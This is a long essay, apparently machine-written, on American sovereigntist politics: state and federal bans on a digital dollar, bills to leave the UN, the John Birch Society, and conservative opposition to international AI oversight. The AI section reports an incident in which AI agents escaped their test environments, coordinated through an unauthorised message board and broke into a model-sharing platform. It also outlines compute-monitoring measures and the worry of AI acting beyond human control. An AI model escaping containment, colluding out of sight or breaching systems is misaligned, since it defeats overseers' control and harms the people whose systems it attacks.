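A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that a central bank issues directly. The balance in an ordinary bank account is a debt that the bank owes its customer. An American CBDC would instead be a debt of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, as a banknote is. Unlike a banknote, it would normally leave a record each time someone spent it.

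The Federal Reserve never proposed to issue a central bank digital currency. In January 2022 it published a discussion paper on the benefits and risks, and said it would not proceed without clear support from the president and Congress. The paper favoured a version in which private companies would run the accounts and check users' identities. The Federal Reserve would not have dealt directly with the public, but users would not have had the anonymity of cash. Two months later President Biden issued an order placing "the highest urgency" on research into a digital dollar.

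Opponents fear that if a central bank digital currency replaced cash, every purchase would pass through a ledger that the government might read. They also worry that software could attach conditions to the money, so that it expired on a certain date or would not pay for ammunition or gasoline. An official could then cut off a dissenter without asking a bank to cooperate or going to court.

Parts of what opponents of central bank digital currency (CBDC) fear already exist. In October 2020, the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave lottery winners digital yuan that expired if they did not spend it within about a week. That same month, Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, said that with a CBDC central banks would have "absolute control" over the rules for its use and the technology to enforce them. American campaigners have replayed a clip of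 his remarks ever since.

Governments can already block payments without a CBDC, however. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze the accounts of some protesting truckers and their supporters under emergency powers. A federal court later ruled that the government had not been justified in using those powers. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to privacy in their bank's records. A CBDC would make such control easier and quicker, and would remove the need to go through a bank that might object. Congress could write privacy rules for it, but a later Congress could repeal them.

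Banks had their own reason to oppose CBDC: customers might move their deposits to the Federal Reserve in a crisis, leaving banks with less to lend. Baker McKenzie's *The Digital Dollar Freeze* (2026) lists this risk alongside surveillance and programmable money.

### South Dakota's commercial code

The Uniform Commercial Code is a set of state laws on sales, loans and payments, which states keep nearly identical to make interstate business easier. In 2022 its drafters proposed amendments for digital assets. South Dakota's legislature passed them easily as House Bill 1193, but Governor Kristi Noem vetoed the bill on 9 March 2023. In her veto letter, Noem (2023) objected that the bill's definition of "money" excluded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin but included central bank digital currencies (CBDCs). She thought this would disadvantage cryptocurrency users. According to DLA Piper's *Action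 on 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code* (2023), she also thought it would make a CBDC easier to adopt.

Noem was right that the drafters had allowed for government-issued digital money, and she could fairly ask why a state should write rules for something that did not exist. But the definition decided technical questions, such as how a lender secures a claim on a borrower's money, and did not authorise the Federal Reserve to issue anything. The old code already defined money as a medium of exchange that a government had authorised or adopted, so it would probably have covered a CBDC too. The amendments also gave cryptocurrency clearer rules of its own, which should have made it easier to trade and borrow against.

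The South Dakota Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative legislators, had petitioned for the veto. The caucus said thousands of people had called or written to Noem about a "China-style" currency, according to The Post Millennial's *Kristi Noem vetoes bill that would have paved the way*. The bill's sponsor, Republican Mike Stevens, replied that the bill involved no conspiracy, WNAX's *SD Governor Kristi Noem Vetoes UCC Revision Bill* reported. The House upheld the veto on 27 March in a 37–30 vote, Fortune (2023) reported. An override needed 47 votes.

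In a Fox News article, *This idea is paving the way for the government to control currency*, Noem pointed out that legislators in many other states were considering similar bills. The texts matched because they came from a single source, the Uniform Law Commission and its partner, the American Law Institute. The commission has been sending identical bills to the states since 1892, but people who already suspected a plan saw the matching texts as evidence of one. South Dakota's bankers also wanted the update, and banks were unlikely to help bring about a currency that could take their deposits.

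The next year Noem's office supported a revised version, according to SDPB's *Uniform Commercial Code updates pass House committee* (2024). She also signed two bills that, according to her press release, block a CBDC in South Dakota.

### What the state bans do

By the end of 2024 at least six states had passed laws against a CBDC: Florida, Indiana and Alabama in 2023, and South Dakota, Louisiana and North Carolina in 2024. North Carolina's legislature had to override a Democratic governor's veto.

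Florida's law, which DeSantis signed in May 2023, excludes a CBDC from the definition of "money" in the state's commercial code. It covers currencies from foreign central banks as well as the Federal Reserve. Florida lenders and courts would have to treat a CBDC as some other kind of property, but the law does not make it a crime to hold, spend or accept one. The law's definition of a CBDC is awkward because it focuses on currency that a central bank makes "directly available to a consumer", while the Federal Reserve's paper favoured distribution through private companies. A court might still apply the law if the Federal Reserve itself processed the payments.

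Louisiana and North Carolina instead bar state bodies from accepting CBDC payments or joining a Federal Reserve test of one. These bans have a firmer legal basis. The federal government could not make states help with a trial, and in *Lane County v. Oregon* (1869) the Supreme Court let a state require taxes to be paid in gold and silver coin even though Congress had made paper money legal tender. But no state could stop the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC, and if Congress made it legal tender for private debts, state judges would have to apply that law.

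### The federal ban

President Trump's Executive Order 14178, of 23 January 2025, prohibited federal agencies from doing anything to establish, issue or promote a CBDC. The order cited financial stability, personal privacy and the "sovereignty of the United States" as reasons. A later president could revoke the order, so opponents of a CBDC wanted a statute.

Tom Emmer of Minnesota, the third-ranking House Republican, sponsored the Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act, which would also stop the Federal Reserve from studying or testing a CBDC. The House passed it in July 2025 by 219 votes to 210, with only two Democrats in favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Leaders Add Central Bank Crypto Ban to Defense Policy Bill* (2025). House leaders added it to the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out. In April 2026 they attached it to an intelligence bill and sent it to the Senate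 again, according to *Whip Emmer's CBDC Ban Legislation Sent to Senate* (2026), a release from Emmer's office. It does not appear to have advanced since.

A narrower ban became law through a housing bill, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which the House passed by 358 votes to 32 in June 2026. Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act* explains that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony and neither signed nor vetoed the bill, so it became law automatically on 11 July. The act bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC to the public, directly or through banks, until the end of 2030. *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Federal Reserve would need Congress's approval to issue one even after that date.

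The ban had little immediate effect because the Federal Reserve was not developing a digital dollar for the public. It also does not fully address concerns about blocked payments. Trump's order promoted stablecoins, private digital tokens that companies back with dollars, and a 2025 federal law requires issuers to be able to freeze them when lawfully ordered to.

### Privacy or world government

Civil libertarians object to any government that can monitor and block people's purchases, whether or not the UN is involved. People who fear one-world government object that national systems with common standards could one day come under an authority Americans cannot vote out. A digital dollar as private as cash would satisfy the civil libertarians, and the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed makes an exception for a currency that "fully preserves the privacy protections" of coins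 and notes.

Politicians mostly use the privacy argument. Emmer spoke of "privacy, freedom, and free market competition", and the America First Policy Institute's *Save Your Bank Account Bill, Now Law* (2026) praised the ban for protecting community banks. Even *America Moves to Ban Fed CBDC*, from the prophecy group Endtime Ministries, reported the ban largely in terms of privacy. The world-government argument appears more openly in Beach's lawsuit and the Birch Society's magazine. Public statements are an imperfect guide to motives, because campaigners who believe both arguments have good reason to lead with the more popular one.

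The world-government argument also needs more evidence. Its supporters can point out that more than 140 countries are exploring CBDCs and that central banks discuss designs with one another. But governments' reasons for building them suggest that they are competing more than uniting. According to Baker McKenzie, observers widely see China's project as a way to rely less on Western payment networks, and the European Central Bank describes its digital euro as protecting "payment sovereignty".

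Polls do not show how many Americans hold each view. In May 2021, 57 per cent approved of requiring proof of vaccination for air travel, sports events and concerts, while 55 per cent disapproved of it for jobs, restaurants and hotels, according to Gallup figures in EHS Today's *States Vary on Vaccine Passports*. Gallup asked about places and did not ask people for their reasons. In 2023 the Cato Institute, which opposed a central bank digital currency, found that 16 per cent of Americans supported one, 34 per cent opposed it and about half had no opinion.

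## How leaving the UN returned to Republican politics, 1997–2026

People who wanted the United States to leave the UN altogether had far fewer allies than opponents of a digital dollar, who could win support without mentioning the UN. Robert Welch took up the cause of leaving for the John Birch Society in 1962, and Congress had done nothing about it when he died in 1985. By 2025 the sponsors of a bill to leave included the chairs of two powerful House committees, but the bill had not advanced.

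### Votes in the House

Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican from Texas, returned to the House in January 1997 after twelve years away and introduced a bill to leave the UN that March. The bill, summarised in ProPublica's *American Sovereignty Restoration Act of 1997* (1997), would have repealed the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, ended the agreement under which the UN has its headquarters in New York, and closed the American mission to the UN. On 4 June Paul offered withdrawal as an amendment to a State Department bill. The House rejected the amendment by 369 votes to 54 (Clerk of the House, 1997, roll call 163).

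Paul then tried to cut US funding for the UN. In July 1999 another of his amendments, apparently also aimed at the UN, failed by 342 to 74. In July 2001 he proposed to bar "any United States contribution to the United Nations or any affiliated agency" (Paul 2001, *Speeches And Statements*). He offered the same text again in 2004 and 2005, but never won as many as 100 votes. In a 2004 speech (reproduced by Vote Smart), he mentioned savings of more than $3 billion but said his real concern was national sovereignty. He also objected to undeclared wars. His case against the UN, unlike Welch's, did not depend on the claim that communists ran it.

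On 27 June 2024 Tom Tiffany, a Wisconsin Republican, offered an amendment in almost the same words. It failed 259 to 149, according to The New American, the Birch Society's magazine. Few if any Democrats can have voted for it, so about two-thirds of House Republicans must have. ProPublica's *House Vote 314* shows that a third of the Republicans who voted in 1999 supported Paul. Tiffany's supporters took little risk, because a Democratic Senate and president would have blocked the cut.

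### Bills to leave

Most measures against the UN never reach a vote. Fordham and Flynn (2022), in *Everything Old Is New Again*, found 292 bills and resolutions between 1973 and 2018 that sought to withdraw the United States from the UN, cut the UN's funding or limit its authority. Only ten reached the floor of either chamber, and one became law. Among all bills on international affairs, about one in five reached the floor.

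The appendix to Fordham and Flynn's article lists eighteen bills to leave the UN: one in 1973, five in the 1980s and at least one in every Congress from 1995. Ron Paul's bill accounts for most of the later ones. After Ron Paul retired in 2013, Paul Broun of Georgia introduced it, followed by Mike Rogers of Alabama.

The current version dates from December 2023, when Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Chip Roy of Texas introduced the Disengaging Entirely From the United Nations Debacle (DEFUND) Act. They reintroduced it in February 2025, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee joined Lee in the Senate, Fox News (2025) reported. Roy's bill started with eight cosponsors, and BillTrack50 now lists seventeen. They include Rogers, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, and Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, who chairs the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor. The House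 and Senate bills both went to committee in February 2025 and do not appear to have moved since. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Far more Republicans will now vote to stop paying the UN, but the number willing to cosponsor a bill to leave it has barely changed, from about fourteen for Paul's bill in 1997 to seventeen.

In a one-page summary, *Disengaging Entirely From the United Nations Debacle (DEFUND) Act* (2025), Lee's office argues that the United States has "ceded incrementally greater sovereignty" to the UN since 1945. It blames customary international law, the rules that lawyers infer from what governments consistently do, which it calls "altogether illusory". It adds that the United States, one of 193 members, pays a fifth of the UN system's costs, mostly by choice. Congressional Digest's *Pros and Cons of Defunding the UN* (2024) puts the US share higher,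 at about a third, or more than $18 billion in 2022.

The point about money is a good argument for cutting contributions but a weak one for leaving, since Congress can stop voluntary payments without leaving the UN. Leaving would also end the compulsory dues and the duty to obey the Security Council, but the United States would give up its veto, which protects its allies as well as itself. When Lee introduced the first version, his other main complaint was that the UN had failed to keep the peace, with "failure upon failure" (Lee, 2023, *Defund Act*). The UN could be bad at stopping wars and still accumulate rules, but someone who thinks it is mostly ineffective has less reason to fear that it will govern Americans.

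The UN Charter does not say how a member can leave. Indonesia left in January 1965 and returned the next year. Under the DEFUND Act, the United States could rejoin only with the Senate's consent and a formal reservation of its right to leave again.

### Texas and Tennessee

State parties took up the cause earlier than most members of Congress. The Texas Republican platform of 2000 called for the country to leave the UN immediately, but the state's governor, George W. Bush, proposed nothing similar when he ran for president that year. Such platforms are better evidence of what activists believe than of what the party will do, because activists at the state convention write them and candidates are free to ignore them.

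In 2024 Tennessee's legislature, which was also strengthening its ban on UN programmes, passed House Joint Resolution 849, a non-binding resolution urging Congress and the president to withdraw the United States from the UN. Dennis Powers and five other representatives sponsored it. The House passed it by 66 to 25 and the Senate by voice vote, according to The New American. Its stated grounds are that the UN "usurps people's ability to govern themselves", is hostile to Israel and gave Venezuela a seat on its Human Rights Council. It also cites the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had already refused to join.

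The resolution also praises NATO and asks for closer ties with it. The New American objected that NATO is a subsidiary of the UN and that a consistent resolution would have called for leaving both. The magazine was wrong about NATO, which takes no orders from the UN. NATO's founding treaty does refer to the UN Charter, and says that members' collective defence measures end once the Security Council has restored peace. But the magazine had noticed a real difference between the Birch Society and Tennessee's legislators, who wanted to leave the UN but did not share the society's general opposition to international commitments.

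### The Birch Society at the conservative conference

The Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC) is an annual gathering of activists and politicians that the American Conservative Union has run since the 1970s. The union accepted the Birch Society as one of many co-sponsors in 2010 but refused it that role in 2012. By March 2023 the society was back with a booth among the stalls selling Trump flags, The Japan Times (2023) reported. At the same conference Donald Trump said that "freaks, neocons, globalists, open borders zealots and fools" had once ruled the Republican Party, according to Michigan Public.

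The society had a booth again in 2024, when the conference's slogan was "Where Globalism Goes to Die". The slogan mattered more than the booth, which does not show that the organisers agreed with the society. In The New American's *Did the Establishment Just Turn Against Globalism?*, the society recalled that one of the conference's founders had steadily attacked the society, and it asked why the conference now seemed to share its position.

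That same week, David Keene defended the old policy in The Washington Times (2024). Keene wrote that his father had thrown troublemakers out of his new tavern so that they would not drive away other customers, and that William F. Buckley had seen that the conservative movement needed to do the same with conspiracy theorists like those in the Birch Society. But Keene chaired the American Conservative Union in 2010, when it let the society co-sponsor the conference. Conservative leaders were evidently enforcing the exclusion unevenly well before Trump ran for president.

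### Did the exclusion work?

Keene thinks Buckley's break with the society in the 1960s kept conspiracy theories at the edge of conservatism for decades, until later leaders stopped trying to keep them there. Several recent historians think the society's members and ideas never left the conservative movement. Edward Miller argues in his biography of Welch, *A Conspiratorial Life* (2021), that the Republican Party came to resemble Welch's movement more than Buckley's. John Huntington's *Far-Right Vanguard* (2021) describes a far right that worked alongside respectable conservatives and pulled them towards its positions. Reynolds finds a similar influence in the society's campaign against sex education, which he treats as an early battle in the culture wars of the 1970s.

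Matthew Dallek, whose *Birchers* (2023) belongs mostly with the second group, also thinks resistance to the society had some effect. AlterNet's *How the 'fringe' John Birch Society's decline offers possible strategies* (2023) summarises an essay in which he drew lessons from the society's decline for containing extremism today. The two accounts are partly about different things, since Buckley could damage an organisation's reputation without changing what its former members believed or how they voted.

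Historians could test the accounts in several ways:

- **Membership:** They could match the society's membership records from the 1960s with later lists of Republican officials and convention delegates. If the exclusion worked, few former members should appear between about 1970 and 2010. The society keeps its membership private, so nobody has done this on a national scale.
- **Donors:** Fred Koch, an oil refiner, was a founding member of the society. His son Charles left it in 1968 after disagreeing with its position on Vietnam, and later helped found the libertarian Cato Institute. Some of the family's money therefore moved from the society to respectable conservatism, but Charles Koch did not bring Welch's conspiracy theory with him.
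- **Careers:** Tim LaHaye went from lecturing at the society's training sessions to helping found the Moral Majority. A few dozen careers like his would support Huntington's account, though historians who look only for former Birchers will overlook the people who gave up politics.
- **Wording:** Lee's bill and Paul's both begin by repealing the 1945 act, and so did a bill of 1973. That proves little, because any bill to leave would have to repeal it. The praise of NATO in Tennessee's resolution is more useful evidence, since nobody would have copied it from the society.

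Fordham and Flynn offer a third explanation, in which the society matters much less. They examined votes in Congress from 1919 to 2002 and found that conservative Republicans had opposed binding international rules since the fight over the League of Nations. In 1954, four years before the society existed, these Republicans almost unanimously supported the Bricker amendment, which would have limited the force of treaties. Members of Congress had reintroduced versions of it sixty-five times by 2018. Helen Chenoweth of Idaho did so in 1997 and 1999. She had been chief of staff to Steve Symms, who had introduced it four times.

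In this account, party leaders did more than Buckley to keep the anti-UN position from shaping policy. Between 1924 and 1995, every Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was less conservative than the average Republican senator. These chairmen let anti-UN bills die, so conservatives could keep sponsoring them without facing the consequences. Jesse Helms ended that arrangement when he took over the committee in 1995. The chairmen's role explains the timing in Congress better than Buckley's magazine does. But we can't tell from voting records where members got their ideas, and the researchers think conservatives kept the old position partly to avoid offending activists. Some of those activists may well have been Birchers.

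### The society and the wider revolt

The society takes much of the credit. In the podcast *The John Birch Society Is Still Winning Big*, Benoit (2023) said that its many years of work were still producing victories, and that the media had credited it for Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. The next year, The New American claimed that the society had grown substantially in members and chapters and regained a prominent role in public debate. The Texas Observer confirms active chapters in Dallas, Houston and central Texas and a new one in Fort Worth. But The Columbian (2024) described the society as largely forgotten, working from "a pair of squat buildings" in small-town Wisconsin, while similar ideas had gone mainstream without it. The society publishes no membership total, and no reliable outside estimate exists to compare with the 60,000 to 100,000 members it had at its peak.

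Many Republicans had reasons to dislike the UN that were unrelated to Welch. About forty of the measures Fordham and Flynn list concern Israel or the Palestinians, beginning with the reaction to the General Assembly's 1975 resolution on Zionism. Opponents of abortion persuaded the Reagan administration to withdraw support from the UN's population fund in 1984, according to Responsible Statecraft (2020). In 2001 the Cato Institute complained, without alleging a conspiracy, that the UN wanted a standby army, a criminal court and a tax on international commerce.

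The Iraq war gave both supporters and opponents a grievance about the UN. Supporters resented the Security Council for refusing to authorise the invasion, while Paul, who voted against the war, objected that the government was using UN resolutions to justify it. In December 2017 the Trump administration left talks on a non-binding UN agreement on migration, saying it would undermine American control of the border. The society says that anger at lockdowns during the pandemic brought it new supporters, and it gained at least as much from the wider revolt as it contributed.

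Trade is the hardest of these explanations to support. Fordham and Flynn found that Republicans from districts with few manufacturing jobs and more white-collar workers were more likely to sponsor anti-UN bills. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Republicans had turned against the UN because their constituents had lost jobs to foreign competition. Fordham and Flynn could not explain the pattern. Their data end in 2018, and they controlled for each member's party and ideology, so they would miss any effect that trade had by helping more conservative candidates win. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that representatives were simply passing on complaints from manufacturing districts.

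Republican sponsorship of anti-UN measures also depended on who was president. Fordham and Flynn estimated that a very conservative House Republican had a 71 per cent chance of sponsoring at least one such measure in a two-year Congress under Democratic presidents, 59 per cent under Reagan, the younger Bush and Trump, and 41 per cent under Nixon, Ford and the elder Bush. Some of the support for Tiffany's amendment in 2024 may therefore have been ordinary opposition to President Biden.

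The John Birch Society probably did more to preserve the idea of leaving the UN than to make it popular. Support for cutting off the UN grew most after 2005, when the society was far smaller than in the 1960s, and the newer supporters mostly cite Israel, wasted money or the UN's failures. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs notes that the second Trump administration has moved to leave the World Health Organization, UNESCO, the Human Rights Council and the Paris climate agreement. But the administration has kept the country in the UN and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), has increased its commitment to some other forms of international cooperation.

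## The charge of world government against AI safety, 2023–2026

While the bills to leave the UN sat in committee, sovereigntists began to oppose a new proposal, international control of artificial intelligence. Some researchers, company heads and governments fear that AI systems will soon be able to help a small group build a biological weapon, or will act against their makers' wishes in ways nobody can stop. Work to prevent this is usually called AI safety. Many of its supporters think no country can do it alone, because a system that escaped control in one country could endanger people in all the others. Their opponents include a free-market policy analyst, a billionaire who lectures on the Antichrist and the John Birch Society's magazine. All of them warn that international control could give too much power to a world authority.

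### Why compute can be tracked

Most plans for international control of AI depend on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute requires physical machines, whereas anyone can copy software in seconds. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Ownership is also concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

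The mildest form of compute monitoring is a reporting threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or had a very large cluster of chips. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A chip register would go further and record who owned each advanced chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed.

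Location checks would help find smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Inspectors could also visit data centres to compare the chips with the register and to check that a company was training only what it had declared. Some researchers want chips to keep sealed records of their computations, which would let inspectors check the training without reading customers' data.

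A country can adopt any of these measures without an international body. Biden's threshold was purely a U.S. rule. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill to require location checks on exported chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Safety advocates want other countries to join because a strict limit in one country could move the work to another.

### An atomic agency for AI

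In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposed international authority for AI could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how a system is used. They also suggested that governments might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. Quartz reported that they would leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

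Watson, of the conservative Hudson Institute, answered the next month that the atomic model had already failed. The obvious example is North Korea, which expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The agency had too little power over North Korea to be called a world government, but its failure also gives supporters of AI limits a reason to ask for a stronger agency.

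The idea gained powerful supporters in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reported signs that AI models were becoming able to train their own successors. It said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if possible. OpenAI then joined Anthropic's call for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo.

In September a group of governments including Germany and Canada called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that the United States had not joined and that the plan resembled Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission in the group.

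On 23 September Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both men also warned against letting one company or country control the technology.

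France called the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject fell within the Council's responsibilities. Sovereigntists have reason to pay attention to that argument because the Council's orders are binding, though the United States could veto any order on AI.

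### What the UN has set up so far

The UN's own AI bodies cannot inspect a data centre or forbid a company to train a model. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote, created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members review existing research and report to the Dialogue once a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The resolution allows them to issue only "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports.

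The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states invited. The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. They declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Tanner and her colleagues add that the panel has a three-year term and that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

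In September 2025 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had denied that the organisation was beginning to regulate AI. "These are not top-down power grabs", he said in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News story. He was right that the two bodies, a panel and a discussion, could not bind anyone. But Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI, so sovereigntists could cite a stated ambition. They also usually argue that the transfer of authority abroad begins with non-binding bodies like these.

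### The critics, from Thierer to Conservative HQ

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, made an early version of the case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argued that worldwide bans or limits on AI would be very hard to enforce, and that a body strong enough to enforce them could itself be a serious danger. He supported continued international talks among governments, developers and professional bodies to agree on good practice, and he did not allege a plot.

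Peter Thiel brought the charge to a much larger audience. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, and paid for much of J.D. Vance's Senate campaign. In June 2025 he told The New York Times that people's "default political solution" to dangers such as nuclear weapons was "one-world governance". He said they would want the same for AI, with a world government controlling all the computers to "log every single keystroke". He wondered whether that would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

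That September, Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* is based on recordings of them. Thiel said this century's Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they wanted world government to stop science. Yudkowsky is an American researcher who believes that building an AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the danger widely known.

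Thiel has since published two essays on the subject in the religious magazine *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the "legionnaires", who do not know whom they serve, build treaties and regulations that a later tyrant could use. In his lectures, Thiel called the United States the most likely centre of both the one-world state and the resistance to it.

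The Birch Society's magazine, The New American, took up Thiel's warning in its issue of 1 November 2025. The cover story, *AI* (Dragu, 2025), is subtitled "The Globalists' Tool for World Government". Dragu, whose family left communist Romania in 1989, argues that the country's dictator might have survived with modern surveillance. He predicts that the UN "will almost certainly pitch some grand plan for international control over our keyboards".

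In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew, the magazine turned its attention to the people giving the warnings. On 9 September, Kyrylenko (2026) asked in her headline for *The “Rogue AI” Scare* whether the alarm was a threat, hype or a "New Globalist Push". Five days later, Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the wave was "an excuse for global control".

Amodei had proposed a role for METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, published by Conservative HQ, a website for conservative activists, Rasley called METR "just another group of globalists who believe in open borders". METR has no international authority, so Rasley was using the word to describe what he thinks its staff believe. His better argument drew on press reports of close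 ties between METR and Anthropic, since people should be able to check whether a company's watchdog is independent of it. He did not oppose safeguards in principle, and wrote that he would worry less about an AI whose highest values came from the Bible and the Constitution.

### The argument from prophecy

These writers make three arguments, and safety advocates need a different answer to each. The first depends on the expectation, common among premillennialists, that a world ruler will appear before Christ returns. John Lennox, a retired Oxford mathematician whom Dragu interviewed, expects a world government because he believes Daniel, 2 Thessalonians and Revelation predict one, and he thinks AI could provide the means. Revelation 13 describes an image that speaks and has people killed if they refuse to worship it. Lennox compares this with a scenario in *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist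 Max Tegmark, in which everyone has to wear a bracelet that reports on them and can give a lethal injection.

Tegmark, a leading safety advocate, meant the scenario as a warning. He and Lennox fear much the same thing, and Lennox wants Christians to help develop AI so that their ethics have some influence. A machine that speaks and demands obedience resembles the image in Revelation at least as closely as a treaty does. The passage therefore does not settle whether a believer should support or oppose limits on AI.

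The prophecy also does not identify who would abuse the technology. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's own surveillance tools. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a reason for caution about the theory, but Thiel's investments cannot show that it is false. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that the theory makes it impossible to discuss any regulation of AI in good faith. Thiel has reportedly also criticized Pope Leo XIV for being open to regulating AI, which gives Christians who accept the pope's authority a particular reason to hesitate to accept the theory.

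### The argument from conspiracy

The second argument is that people who want world government are using or inventing the danger from AI. Most of the evidence in Dragu's cover story concerns national governments and private companies: China's cameras, American spy agencies that buy personal data, and the law that lets them collect some communications without a warrant. This evidence gives good reason to worry about surveillance but does not show that anyone is planning a world government. His prediction about the UN came partly true within a year, when some twenty governments proposed an oversight body. Their proposal called for tests of advanced models but included nothing about keyboards.

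Safety advocates can answer that they make their proposals in public and that some of the dangers have already appeared. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rasley himself reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face weeks later, so it is unlikely to have been staged. The incident does not show that AI systems have lasting goals of their own. Someone could also accept that it happened and still think an international agency is a bad response.

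A more ordinary suspicion is that large AI companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This would not require a conspiracy, and it is a reason to examine the details of anything Altman and Amodei propose. But the companies are also asking for inspections of their own work, which could cost them a great deal.

### The argument from surveillance

The third argument, which Thierer made without appealing to religion or conspiracy, is much harder to answer. If one unmonitored laboratory could cause a catastrophe, partial control would not be enough. Inspectors would need access everywhere, and someone would have to deal with countries that refused it. The resulting system might have many of the powers of a world government, whatever its founders intended.

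Supporters of compute monitoring reply that Thiel overstates its scale. They want to monitor a few hundred large data centres, which does not require reading anyone's keystrokes. The New American made a similar, smaller mistake when it printed Thiel's phrase "global compute governance" as "global compute[r] governance". As a policy term, "compute" refers to large stocks of specialised chips, though Thiel himself went on to talk about all computers. Some campaigners for limits on AI also object to surveillance. According to CoinGeek, a campaign for international "red lines" on AI gave a ban on its use for mass surveillance as one example, although the campaign did not endorse any particular list.

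This reply is convincing while dangerous systems need enormous data centres, but that may not last. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, a training run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 3 × 10²¹, which a single top chip of 2023 could do in about three months. Supporters can say that the largest data centres will still reach any dangerous ability first, so watching them would give years of warning. But if the ability itself is the danger, the authorities would eventually have to monitor much smaller computers or give up.

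In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky called for governments to "track all GPUs sold", meaning the chips used for AI, and to lower the permitted size of training runs as methods improved. He was willing to see countries bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggested requiring an international authority to monitor anyone who owned more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Eight such chips cost more than $200,000, so the rule would not affect a family computer. Yudkowsky proposes a treaty between governments, not a world state. But the treaty would cover private owners of nine chips and be backed by military force, which comes close to what sovereigntists describe.

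Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance even more directly in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asked what would happen if someone invented a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city. He concluded that making such a world safe would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". As an illustration, he imagined everyone on earth wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious.

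Thiel's supporters can fairly cite this passage, but Bostrom was thinking mainly about cheap weapons, and the passage is not a plan for regulating AI. He wrote that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers how people could misuse such a system. He also recognised that it could make tyranny easier. His case for surveillance depends on whether the world is vulnerable in this way, which he left open.

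### The American government's position

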